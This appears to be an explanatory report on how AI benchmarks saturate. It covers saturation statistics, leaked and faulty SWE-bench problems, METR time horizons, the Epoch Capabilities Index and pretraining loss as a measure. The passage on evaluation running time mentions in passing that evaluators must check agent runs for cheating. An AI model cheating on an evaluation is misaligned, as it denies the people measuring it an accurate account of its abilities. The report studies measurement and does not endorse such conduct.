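Some of these changes matter less than they seem to, because the category borders don't match the usual test of significance. A gap has to reach 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 95% level, which corresponds to an S of about 0.02. With the full item count, the gap on MATH-500 is about 1.4 standard errors, so it could still be due to chance, even though its S of 0.14 counts as "low" saturation. If only five equally good models took a test, chance alone would put the first about 1.6 standard errors ahead of the fifth on average.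 MATH-500 therefore barely separates its top models under either assumption. The choice of assumption matters more for LiveCodeBench, where the gap grows from half a standard error to almost three.

Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root to keep test size from dominating the index. This is partly reasonable because the ordinary formula leaves out real sources of noise. Leaderboards often differ in their prompts and scoring. Tests can also include groups of related questions, such as several about one reading passage, which provide less information than the same number of separate questions. But the square root does not estimate any of this noise, and it is very severe on large tests. With 10,000 items, the ordinary formula puts the gap between 90% and 88% at 4.5 standard errors, which would normally be enough to establish which model is better on that test, but the index still rates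 the test as highly saturated.

The index also treats the two scores as independent, although both models answered the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends comparing models question by question, because much of the noise from the choice of questions affects both models equally and cancels out. Suppose the models in the 400-item example disagree on only 16 questions, and the better one gets 12 of those right. The gap is still two points, but its standard error falls to about one point, so S is 0.02, compared with 0.44 or 0.96 before. This calculation requires each model's results on individual questions, which a leaderboard of total scores doesn't provide.

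When a study compares five models, the gap between first and fifth is the largest of ten pairwise gaps, so it needs a stricter threshold for statistical significance than a single planned comparison. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) develops tests for comparing several models at once. However, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

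### What the 60 benchmarks showed

Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks, including 14 with very high saturation. Using the full item count instead of its square root could only lower these numbers, so the claim that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated depends partly on that choice.

The study also looked for properties that saturated benchmarks share. Twenty-three researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, question format, languages, origin and other features. A regression estimated how each feature related to S with the others held constant. Test size and age were the most consistent predictors, with larger tests less saturated and older tests more saturated.

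The result for test size follows partly from the formula. In the worked example, increasing the test from 400 to 10,000 items lowered S from 0.96 to 0.82 with no change in the scores. Making tests longer is still good advice, because a longer test can detect smaller differences.

Of the benchmarks released within the past 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. This difference was not statistically significant on its own, and age was a consistent predictor only in the regression. The regression accounts for about 88% of the variation in S, but with this many features and only 60 benchmarks, it may not predict saturation in new ones.

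Age helps explain some other differences. English-only tests were more often saturated than multilingual ones, but they were also 16 months older on average. Citation counts had no significant link with saturation after Akhtar and colleagues allowed for age. Tests that require a written answer were no less saturated than multiple-choice tests. Tests written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age, which suggests that careful question writing helps, although the two groups differ in other ways.

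Another weak point was that many of the leaderboards were out of date. The top five on MATH-500 were all models from 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, no longer report scores on MATH-500. They may have dropped it because it is saturated, but they could also be saving money or choosing tests that make their models look better. In any of these cases, the top of an old leaderboard can stay the same even as newer models are released.

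### Whether secret questions help

Many test designers keep their questions private so that developers can't train on them. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between private and public tests, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a large benefit. The slides therefore go too far in listing the protective effect of private tests among the myths the study has busted. Suppose half of all public tests are saturated and keeping a test private lowers the risk to 25%. There would still be a 26% chance of finding at least two of the four private tests saturated, which would look like no benefit.

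Better evidence comes from a test with both public and private questions. *GIM* (2026) introduced a benchmark whose tasks combine several kinds of thinking, and estimated the ability of 47 model configurations separately on the public and private questions. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of about 0.97, and no model did noticeably better on the public questions. But GIM was new, so the models had probably had little chance to learn its public questions, and the result is only weak evidence about a test that has been online for years.

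Benchmark leaks can change which model looks best. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training, across 20 benchmarks. Some could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. When leaked questions earned no credit, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed.

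The saturation index can't detect whether models have memorised a test. If all the leading models have, their scores bunch together, but if only one has, it pulls ahead and the test looks less saturated, although the gap reflects memory more than skill. Keeping a test secret can therefore make its scores more trustworthy even if it doesn't delay saturation, because models can still saturate the test by becoming more capable.

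### Crowded scores and high scores

The definition of saturation requires scores near the ceiling, but the index measures only how close the scores are to each other. Akhtar and colleagues rarely had a reliable estimate of the ceiling, so they used the best score so far instead, which means the best model is always at the ceiling. On a new 400-item test where the best model scores 2% and the fifth scores 1%, S would be 0.93, even though the models fail almost all of the tasks. LiveBench had the highest S in the table, though its top score was only about 79%, and Akhtar and colleagues describe it as a case of stagnation.

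*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) applied the index to different kinds of task. The highly saturated mathematics tests all had near-perfect top scores, while most writing tests were highly saturated at scores well below the maximum. Majumdar's explanation is that a mathematics problem determines its answer, while the quality of a story depends largely on the reader's taste, which no model can know in advance. Writing tests would then have a real ceiling below 100%. This is plausible, but models with similar training may also share weaknesses in writing, which would produce the same crowding of scores. If a later model scored clearly above the group, that would show the old top score wasn't the ceiling.

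Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, used a simpler rule based only on how high models score. They collected results for 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used, and counted a benchmark as saturated once any model scored at least 80%. By that rule, 27 were saturated. The other 25 consisted of 15 benchmarks from 2025, eight from 2024 and two from before 2023.

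This is similar to the 29 out of 60 that Akhtar and colleagues found, but the two results don't confirm each other because they measure different things. LiveBench was just below 80%, yet its scores were extremely close together. A 400-item test with scores of 85% and 60% would pass the 80% threshold, but its S would be only 0.03. The age pattern is also much stronger in the 52-benchmark study, partly because a benchmark that has passed 80% stays past it and older benchmarks have had more time to get there. Designers also make new tests hard for current models, so it isn't surprising that most of the unsolved ones were recent. The data went up to about August 2025, and more of the 25 unsolved benchmarks have probably passed 80% since then. Deveci and Ataman expected many to do so within one or two years.

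Other thresholds give different answers. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) sets the threshold at 90%. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares the top model with the median one and excludes only four benchmarks because the gap was too small. A benchmark can show a large gap between the top and median models and still not separate the best two.

For measuring how fast AI improves, how high the scores are matters more than how close together they are. If the five best models score between 50% and 52% one year and between 70% and 72% the next, a 400-item test has an S of about 0.98 in both years. The scores can't be used to tell which company is ahead, but they clearly show a gain of about 20 points. A test on which the best model already scores 99% can't show a gain that large, even if the other models score much lower.

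### When saturation means that models have mastered a skill

Akhtar and colleagues say that if a test is well designed and measures a clearly defined skill, scores bunched near its ceiling may mean the models have mastered that skill. The index can't establish this, because it uses only the scores. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) points out that models can sometimes pick the right option on a multiple-choice test without seeing the question. A high score on such a test is poor evidence of the skill it is supposed to measure. The case for mastery is stronger if the remaining errors come from faulty questions and the models do equally well on new questions of the same kind.

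A test may have too few items to show differences that matter in practice. Over a million jobs, a model that fails 1% of the time makes 10,000 mistakes, while one that fails 0.1% of the time makes 1,000. On a 200-item test, the first would make about two mistakes and the second probably none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test would need more than 500 items for the expected gap to reach two standard errors.

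Adding questions helps only if some models get them wrong. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined 12 models' results on a 406-question test of Indian financial regulation. All 12 answered 143 questions correctly and all 12 missed another five, so more than a third of the test did nothing to separate the models. Another third, 134 questions, supplied 69% of the test's power to tell models apart. Even less of a test may be useful when some questions have leaked. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that much of the remaining information then comes from the few hard questions that models haven't seen.

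Models with equal scores can differ in how they reach their answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether those differences reveal which model is more capable. The researchers picked questions that the three best models from the previous half-year had all answered correctly. They collected newer models' correct answers, along with the models' reasoning and tool use, and had another AI model compare the answers in pairs. They used these comparisons to predict how well 16 newer models would do on harder questions in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

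The predictions had less than a fifth the error of a baseline that assigned every newer model the average ability of the older ones. That baseline was very crude, but the scores alone supported no better estimate, because every answer in the comparison was correct. The models therefore still differed in skill after their scores on the easy questions had stopped showing it.

The method was not reliable enough to replace a harder test. In mathematics and science, it failed to beat the baseline in four of ten half-year periods. It also underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which had learned to work through problems at length before answering. The method may therefore be least reliable when a new kind of training makes models improve unusually fast.

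## Tests that ran out, and why harder ones are difficult to make

Developers usually replace an exhausted test with a harder one. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, then the standard test of AI coding, and recommended a successor, but it later withdrew that recommendation.

### Two tests built on existing code

Each problem in SWE-bench Verified comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects, whose developers have already fixed it. The model receives the original report of the fault and the code from before the fix, and has to repair the code. The result depends on tests the model can't see, some of which check that the fault is gone and others that nothing else has broken.

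The original SWE-bench, from 2023, contained many unfair problems. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the benchmark's problems, with three engineers checking each one, and kept 500. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 developers took part, and perhaps 5–10% of the 500 problems still contained errors.

Anthropic reports that models went from scoring in the low single digits on SWE-bench to saturating it in two years. Progress seemed to slow near the end, when the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the test caused the slowdown, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of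 the audited problems.

Most of these faults made correct solutions fail. One problem was to make a diagramming tool read Python's type hints. The hidden tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a working solution that used any other name failed. In another problem, the project's developers had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests covered all three even though the description covered only one.

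The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the test. A model that failed those and solved all the others would score about 84%. The best models were already close to that limit, so the slowdown is poor evidence that they had stopped improving.

Yet in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. To score above 84%, a model has to pass some of the faulty problems, which is easier if it has seen the answers. OpenAI had already found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that seemed almost impossible. One required a setting called `edit_only`, which the problem description didn't mention. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced the setting.

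OpenAI then had GPT-5 question models from three companies to see what they had memorized. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from one fix word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's ID, reproduced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers. These examples show that answers had leaked, but they don't show how many points the leaks added to any model's score. Mythos Preview wasn't among the models questioned, and it may have guessed some of what the tests required.

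The recommended successor, SWE-Bench Pro, has longer and more realistic tasks. Frontier models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this test as well. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher marked 27% of the tasks as broken, and a separate review by engineers marked 34%.

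Some of these faults made correct solutions fail, but the engineers also reported that 9.4% of tasks had tests that checked too little and let incomplete solutions pass. The highest possible honest score therefore can't be worked out from the number of faulty tasks alone. It would be about 70% if every fault made correct work fail.

CORE-Bench ran out even sooner. It gives a model the code and data behind a published paper, and the model has to rerun the code and confirm the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. Anthropic calls reproducing results a prerequisite for original research, but the two rejected papers in the Kirgis study suggest that it is not sufficient.

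### How METR turns success rates into hours

METR's time horizon is meant to stay useful for longer than an ordinary benchmark score. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to attempt them. A task's length is the average time of the successful attempts. Training a simple classifier takes people about 45 minutes, for example, and Understanding AI describes a task of about eight hours that involves writing custom code for graphics chips.

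An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the agent should succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

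The horizon measures difficulty in human working time, and an agent usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would. The human times come from people new to the code, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them with what a new hire or freelancer would need. At a 50% success rate, an agent's chances can still vary widely between tasks of the same length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. It always solved about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

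This method puts very different models on one scale. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. Claude Opus 3 reached about four minutes in March 2024. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached about an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours.

The scale has no upper limit in principle, but the available tasks limit what it can measure. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Opus 4.6 still solved more than 80% of the set, and its estimated horizon was 12 hours, with an upper bound of about 60. According to The Decoder, METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March and could say only that its horizon was at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these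 tasks.

Estimating the task length at which a model fails half the time requires enough tasks that it fails. Suppose the 20 longest tasks in a set each take people eight hours, and b is known to be 1. The estimated horizon is then eight hours multiplied by the ratio of solved to unsolved tasks. A model that solves 14 gets about 19 hours, one that solves 16 gets 32, and one that solves 18 gets 72. Solving four more tasks therefore raises the estimate from about half a working week to almost two weeks. If a model solves all 20, the formula gives no finite answer.

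The choice of curve also matters more in that range. METR (2026) tried several changes to the model and found that most reasonable ones would lower the recent 50% horizons. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) let the data determine how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, so going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

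The trend has held up better than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

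### What METR has done since

METR's public page still listed 8 May as its last update on 6 October, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on a new task set, which contains much longer tasks and some that call for judgment.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can do tasks with checkable answers that would take a person about a week, and that this time horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new task set are estimates, which lets METR measure beyond the 16-hour limit. But if people tend to underestimate the time long jobs take, every long horizon will be too short.

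The models have done worse on the judgment tasks. In one, they had to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. METR did rate recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That suggests improvement, but there are too few such tasks to fit a trend.

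METR has also tried a measure that doesn't need ever longer tasks. It gave participants the same job, speeding up a program that fine-tunes a model, and randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) found that people using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. Nobody had to work without AI, a requirement that drove developers away from METR's earlier trial. The design measures how much one model helps compared with another, not the total gain from AI, and this pilot covered only one task.

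### Fifty unpublished physics problems

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a new test can be nearly exhausted by the time it appears. The team asked physicists for the hardest problems they could supply that related to current research and had answers that were easy to check, hard to guess and not available anywhere. Many contributors changed the conditions of a calculation they had already published. One problem changed a black hole calculation from five dimensions to four, which took one of the original paper's authors about a day. Other experts would have needed several days, and most physicists could not have attempted it.

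GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of $2.33. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and the open model GLM 5.3 solved 21, so the test still separates weaker models. Astra solved 46 without web search, even though many problems rely on formulas from the literature. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorised much of that literature.

Astra had received a lower score when its answers were first marked. When the experts checked its apparent mistakes, they found subtle errors in several of their own solutions, and Astra was right in each of those cases. The one problem it still got wrong required working backwards from a curve to its equation and involved some wordplay. No other model solved that problem either.

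The correction was fair, but a review prompted by a model's disagreement can't find errors that the model shares with the answer key. Some contributors had used AI to help solve their problems, so shared errors are possible. Each agent was also run only once, so a difference of two or three problems could easily arise by chance.

These are calculations with a definite answer, which Chandra and colleagues call "turn-the-crank" problems. In their experience, which they say they cannot quantify, agents are still poor at choosing interesting questions or moving to a simpler question when the original proves too hard.

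### Why replacements cost so much

Expert time is the most obvious cost. If METR wanted two people to complete each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours, it would need

2 × 50 × 32 = 3,200 hours

of skilled work, or more than a year and a half for one person working full time. At the $150 an hour that METR paid developers in its 2025 trial, this comes to $480,000. People also fail long tasks, and METR's method averages only the successful attempts, so the real bill would be higher. This probably explains why the new set relies mostly on estimates.

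Checking also costs money. Engineers did about 5,100 reviews to produce SWE-bench Verified, and the later audit still found faults in at least a sixth of the problems they kept. These were fairly short coding problems. A week-long task is harder to review because the reviewer has to understand a week's work before judging whether the instructions and grading are fair.

Building a test can also take longer than releasing a new model. In November 2025, METR (2025) was already building longer tasks because frontier models could do many of its existing ones. The enlarged set came out at the end of January 2026, and METR (2026) described it as nearly saturated in its February progress report. Much longer tasks followed in November 2026. By then OpenAI had gone from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6.2 Astra. Designers therefore have to build tests for models that don't exist yet, and every current model may score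 zero on a test that hard.

Running the test also takes time. METR runs each task six times, and the whole evaluation usually takes one to two weeks, partly because equipment fails and people have to check for cheating. More computers let an evaluator run many tasks at once, but they don't shorten a task that takes the agent three days. According to The Information, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said at a conference in July 2026 that evaluating a model could eventually take longer than training it. If that happens, companies will have to choose between waiting for the results and releasing models without them.

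Keeping a test private prevents some leaks, but its errors may last longer because outsiders can't check it. OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because it had the problems, the tests and the correct fixes. Private questions can still leak when they are sent to a model, so METR will run its private tasks on an open model only through a provider that doesn't keep the data. Answers can also become public for ordinary reasons, as happened with one TheoPhysEval solution after the experiments had ended.

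Spending more helps least when the model knows more than the person grading it. An error in TheoPhysEval's answer key was discovered because the answers were numbers that the experts could recalculate. A mistaken judgment about an essay or a research plan would be harder to detect. AI can help with checking, and OpenAI says agents made flaws in SWE-Bench Pro easier to find than they would have been a short time ago. But the agents and engineers did not fully agree about what was wrong with the tasks, and if they disagreed about a question that no human reviewer fully understood, someone would still have to decide which to believe.

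### Which tests are still hard

The claim that no hard tests remain is closest to true in cybersecurity. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that the company's agents had surpassed every public benchmark in the field within four weeks (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*). By late 2025 the company considered those benchmarks useless. Slater sells AI agents, so the claim makes his product look good, but other testers in the industry have also moved to longer, more realistic attacks.

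The claim is false for the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do and counts how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's launch announcement for Claude Fable 5.2 reported scores of 41.3% for that model and about 21% each for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. These scores leave plenty of room for improvement and clearly separate Fable 5.2 from the other two models.

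The test may not stay useful for long. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose from about 0.026 to 0.70 in 13 months, doubling roughly every 2.7 months. At that pace, the best score would pass 80% around June 2027. This forecast is very weak because it rests on only two data points. Judges may also never prefer or accept the agent's version of some projects, in which case the highest possible score would be below 100%.

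The coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. It grades code on whether a project's maintainers would accept it, which is a stricter standard than SWE-bench's because code can pass every test and still be too messy to keep. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. On RSI Bench, the best model closed less than a third of the gap.

Everyday office work can still challenge models that score near the maximum on many conventional tests. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Grading by hand also separated two models that are roughly level on Epoch's index of many benchmarks, with GPT-6.2 Astra scoring 17 points below Fable 5.2.

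These tests are expensive to repeat because graders have to read the work. Epoch had to grade the results against its own standard, and other graders might apply that standard differently and give different scores. SWE-bench Verified was cheap to run and gave everyone the same pass or fail result, which is largely why it became a standard. There is a shortage of hard tests that anyone can run automatically and whose results can be compared over several years.

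Comparisons with real work also suggest that benchmarks overstate how long a job AI agents can handle. Faisal describes a calculation that the investor Ramez Naam made from data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. On real tasks at OpenAI, agents reached 80% success only for jobs of about 16 minutes, while estimates based on METR's chart were 41 times as long. At Google, the jobs were nine minutes long and the estimates were 33 times as long. The tasks and the grading differ too much for these ratios to be precise, but differences in grading alone would have to be enormous to explain gaps this large.

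### Unsolved problems as tests

Unsolved problems can be used as tests because their answers can't be in the training data, and nobody has to write an answer key. In mathematics, a proof-checking program can verify a solution even if no person could have found it, which helps when graders know less than the model. AI agents have already passed some tests of this kind. Chandra and colleagues mention the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million-dollar prize.

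However, each open problem can serve as a test only once. After a proof is published, later models can learn it, so the problem no longer tests them fairly. A problem's difficulty is also unknown until someone solves it. Experts have tried for decades to solve some open problems, while others remain open because hardly anyone has tried them. If a model solves two of ten open problems in June and its successor solves four of another ten in December, the second set may have been easier.

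One remedy is to give both sets to the same model. If the June model also solves four of the December problems, the newer model has shown no advantage. This works as long as the company keeps the old model available and nobody has updated its training data. Even then, ten problems are too few to detect anything but a large difference. A model can also fail the entire set, and then the result doesn't show whether it came close.

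First Proof, a mathematics challenge, avoids part of the difficulty by using research problems whose solutions exist but haven't been published, so the organisers know that each problem is solvable and have some idea how hard it was for a person. But people have to judge the proofs. The project released two batches of problems in the first half of 2026, and each batch has to be new because the solutions to earlier problems become public.

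Outside mathematics it is harder to tell whether a model has succeeded. A new theory in physics may need an experiment, and a new drug may need years of trials. AI research has the same problem to a lesser degree, because a method that looks better on small models still has to be tested on a large one. An open problem in AI research would be a good test of whether AI can improve AI, but checking the answer might cost as much as a training run.

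## Measures of capability with no top score

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, as Epoch AI points out, so a single test can't track progress for long. A capability index avoids this problem by placing many tests, and the models that took them, on one scale that doesn't stop at 100%. Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, doesn't stop at 100% either, and it needs no test questions.

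### How an index joins old tests to new ones

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and draws on item response theory, which specialists in educational testing developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Each model gets a capability, C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, on the same scale, much as chess ratings can cover both players and puzzles. Each benchmark also has a slope, α, which describes how quickly scores on it rise as models become more capable. A model's expected score is

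1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When a model's capability C equals a benchmark's difficulty D, its expected score is 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI, a puzzle test, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. A model whose capability rises from 140 to 150 should go from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

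A program estimates these capabilities, difficulties and slopes by finding the values that best fit all the scores together. It doesn't use the models' release dates or training compute.

Overlapping results let the program compare models that never took the same test. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 0.1, and the first has a difficulty of 130. An old model scores 50% on the first test, so its capability is 130. A second model took both tests. It scored 88% on the first, which implies a capability of about 150. Given that capability, its score of 27% on the second test implies that the test has a difficulty of about 160. A new model took only the second test and scored 73%, which implies a capability of about 170, or about 40 points above the old model.

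That result depends heavily on the slope of the second test. If the slope is 0.05, the same scores imply a difficulty of 170 and put the new model at 190. One model that took both tests isn't enough to determine the slope, because it could score 27% on either a steep test of moderate difficulty or a shallow test of greater difficulty. Several models of different ability have to take both tests, and if few have, the link between the tests is weak.

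The scores also don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. For example, adding ten points to every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty changes none of the predictions. Epoch therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two.

Anthropic adapted Epoch's program to make its own version, the AECI. The online note *Epoch AI* reports that the AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most internal to Anthropic. The internal and public data overlap little, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable.

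The two scales have diverged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on both. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 on the ECI, while *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, puts it at 174.6 on the AECI. The gain between the two models is therefore 34 points on the ECI and almost 45 on the AECI. Part of the difference may come from how the models were run, since Anthropic tests Claude in its best internal configuration.

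### Why an index still needs new tests

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* lists "saturation-proof" first among the index's features. The scale is saturation-proof because it has no maximum, but the tests that supply its data are not. The curve of test score against capability is almost flat near 100%, so even a large gain in capability barely changes the score.

Item response theory puts a number on this. Let p be the probability that a model answers a question correctly. A one-point gain in capability raises p by about αp(1 − p), and the variance of the result on one question is p(1 − p). The information that the question gives about capability is the square of the first quantity divided by the second:

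[αp(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = α²p(1 − p)

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time and about 0.02 when it succeeds 98% of the time. A test on which the model scores 98% therefore needs about 13 times as many questions to give the same precision as one on which it scores 50%. With a slope of 0.1, 400 questions at 50% success measure capability with a standard error of one point. At 98% success the standard error is 3.6 points, and reducing it to one would take about 5,100 questions. The standard error is just as large at 2% success, so a test that is far too hard is equally uninformative.

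Faulty questions cause an error that a longer test doesn't remove. The formula assumes that scores can approach 100%. If faulty questions cap scores at 94% and nobody corrects for this, a model that answers every sound question gets an estimated capability about 28 points above the test's difficulty, again with a slope of 0.1, however capable it is.

Epoch includes a model in the ECI only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. A future model that scored above 90% on all but three of its tests would get no ECI until someone gave it harder ones. The index can use tests that only some models have taken, but people still have to build harder tests as models improve.

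### What a point on the scale means

Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number". Within a single benchmark, each additional point multiplies a model's odds of success by a constant factor, but that factor differs between benchmarks. A ten-point increase multiplies the odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8.2 on ARC-AGI. Neither factor measures how much more useful the model has become.

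Rankings of models are much more reliable than estimates of how fast they are improving, because stretching part of a capability scale changes the apparent rate of progress but leaves the models in the same order. For example, if time horizons grow from one hour to two and then to four over equal periods, progress is steady when measured in doublings but accelerating when measured in hours.

Zhu (2026) ran into this problem in *The Price of Intelligence* when estimating how fast the price of AI falls for a given level of capability. Using a capability scale built from benchmark scores, Zhu found that prices roughly halved each year (a fall of 0.73 log points). Leaving out benchmarks that may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of the models (the two rankings had a correlation of 0.998), but it changed the distances between them enough to move the estimated rate by 0.49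 log points a year.

A claim that progress has doubled in speed is therefore more convincing if it holds on scales with different designs. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models. Progress probably did speed up in 2024, but the near-doubling applies to the ECI, not to AI progress in general.

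A single score also doesn't show what a model is good at. Lee puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the ECI, two points above Fable 5.1. On mathematics benchmarks alone, Astra scores 170, a record, but on software engineering it scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. The software score may be more relevant for judging how much a model could contribute to AI research.

A two-point difference may also be within the margin of error. Epoch's data gave Gemini 3 Pro an index of 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that Epoch changed its statistical method in 2026 partly to get better-justified ranges. Even a well-calculated range depends on the benchmarks in the index and on the assumption that scores on all of them follow the same kind of curve.

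### How well a model predicts text

Developers measure pretraining loss by checking how much probability the model gave to each token that actually came next in text they kept out of the training data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words, and the developers look up the probability it gave to "chocolate". They take the negative natural logarithm of this probability, do the same for every other token, and average the results.

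Suppose a model gave probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80% to three tokens. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. The loss is their average, about 0.77, and a better model has a lower loss. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.2. This means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice between 2.2 equally likely tokens.

The measure takes little work because nobody has to write questions or grade answers, and developers can take it before post-training begins. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

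The loss has no top score, but it does have a floor above zero, because the next word is partly a matter of chance. Nobody knows how high that floor is, which makes it hard to interpret a given fall. The loss fell from 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra to 0.732 for OpenAI's best model in November 2026. That means avoidable error fell by almost half if the floor is 0.70, but by about a ninth if it is 0.50.

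### The curves from OpenAI and Anthropic

Companies rarely publish their models' losses, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, did so on 22 November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) plots the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out data from OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki argues that developers should use the measure to compare models and to inform shared safety standards.

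The loss then changed little for almost three years. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports several reasons for caution. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out data. Ord also noted that recent models train more heavily on code, which would improve their predictions of code in particular.

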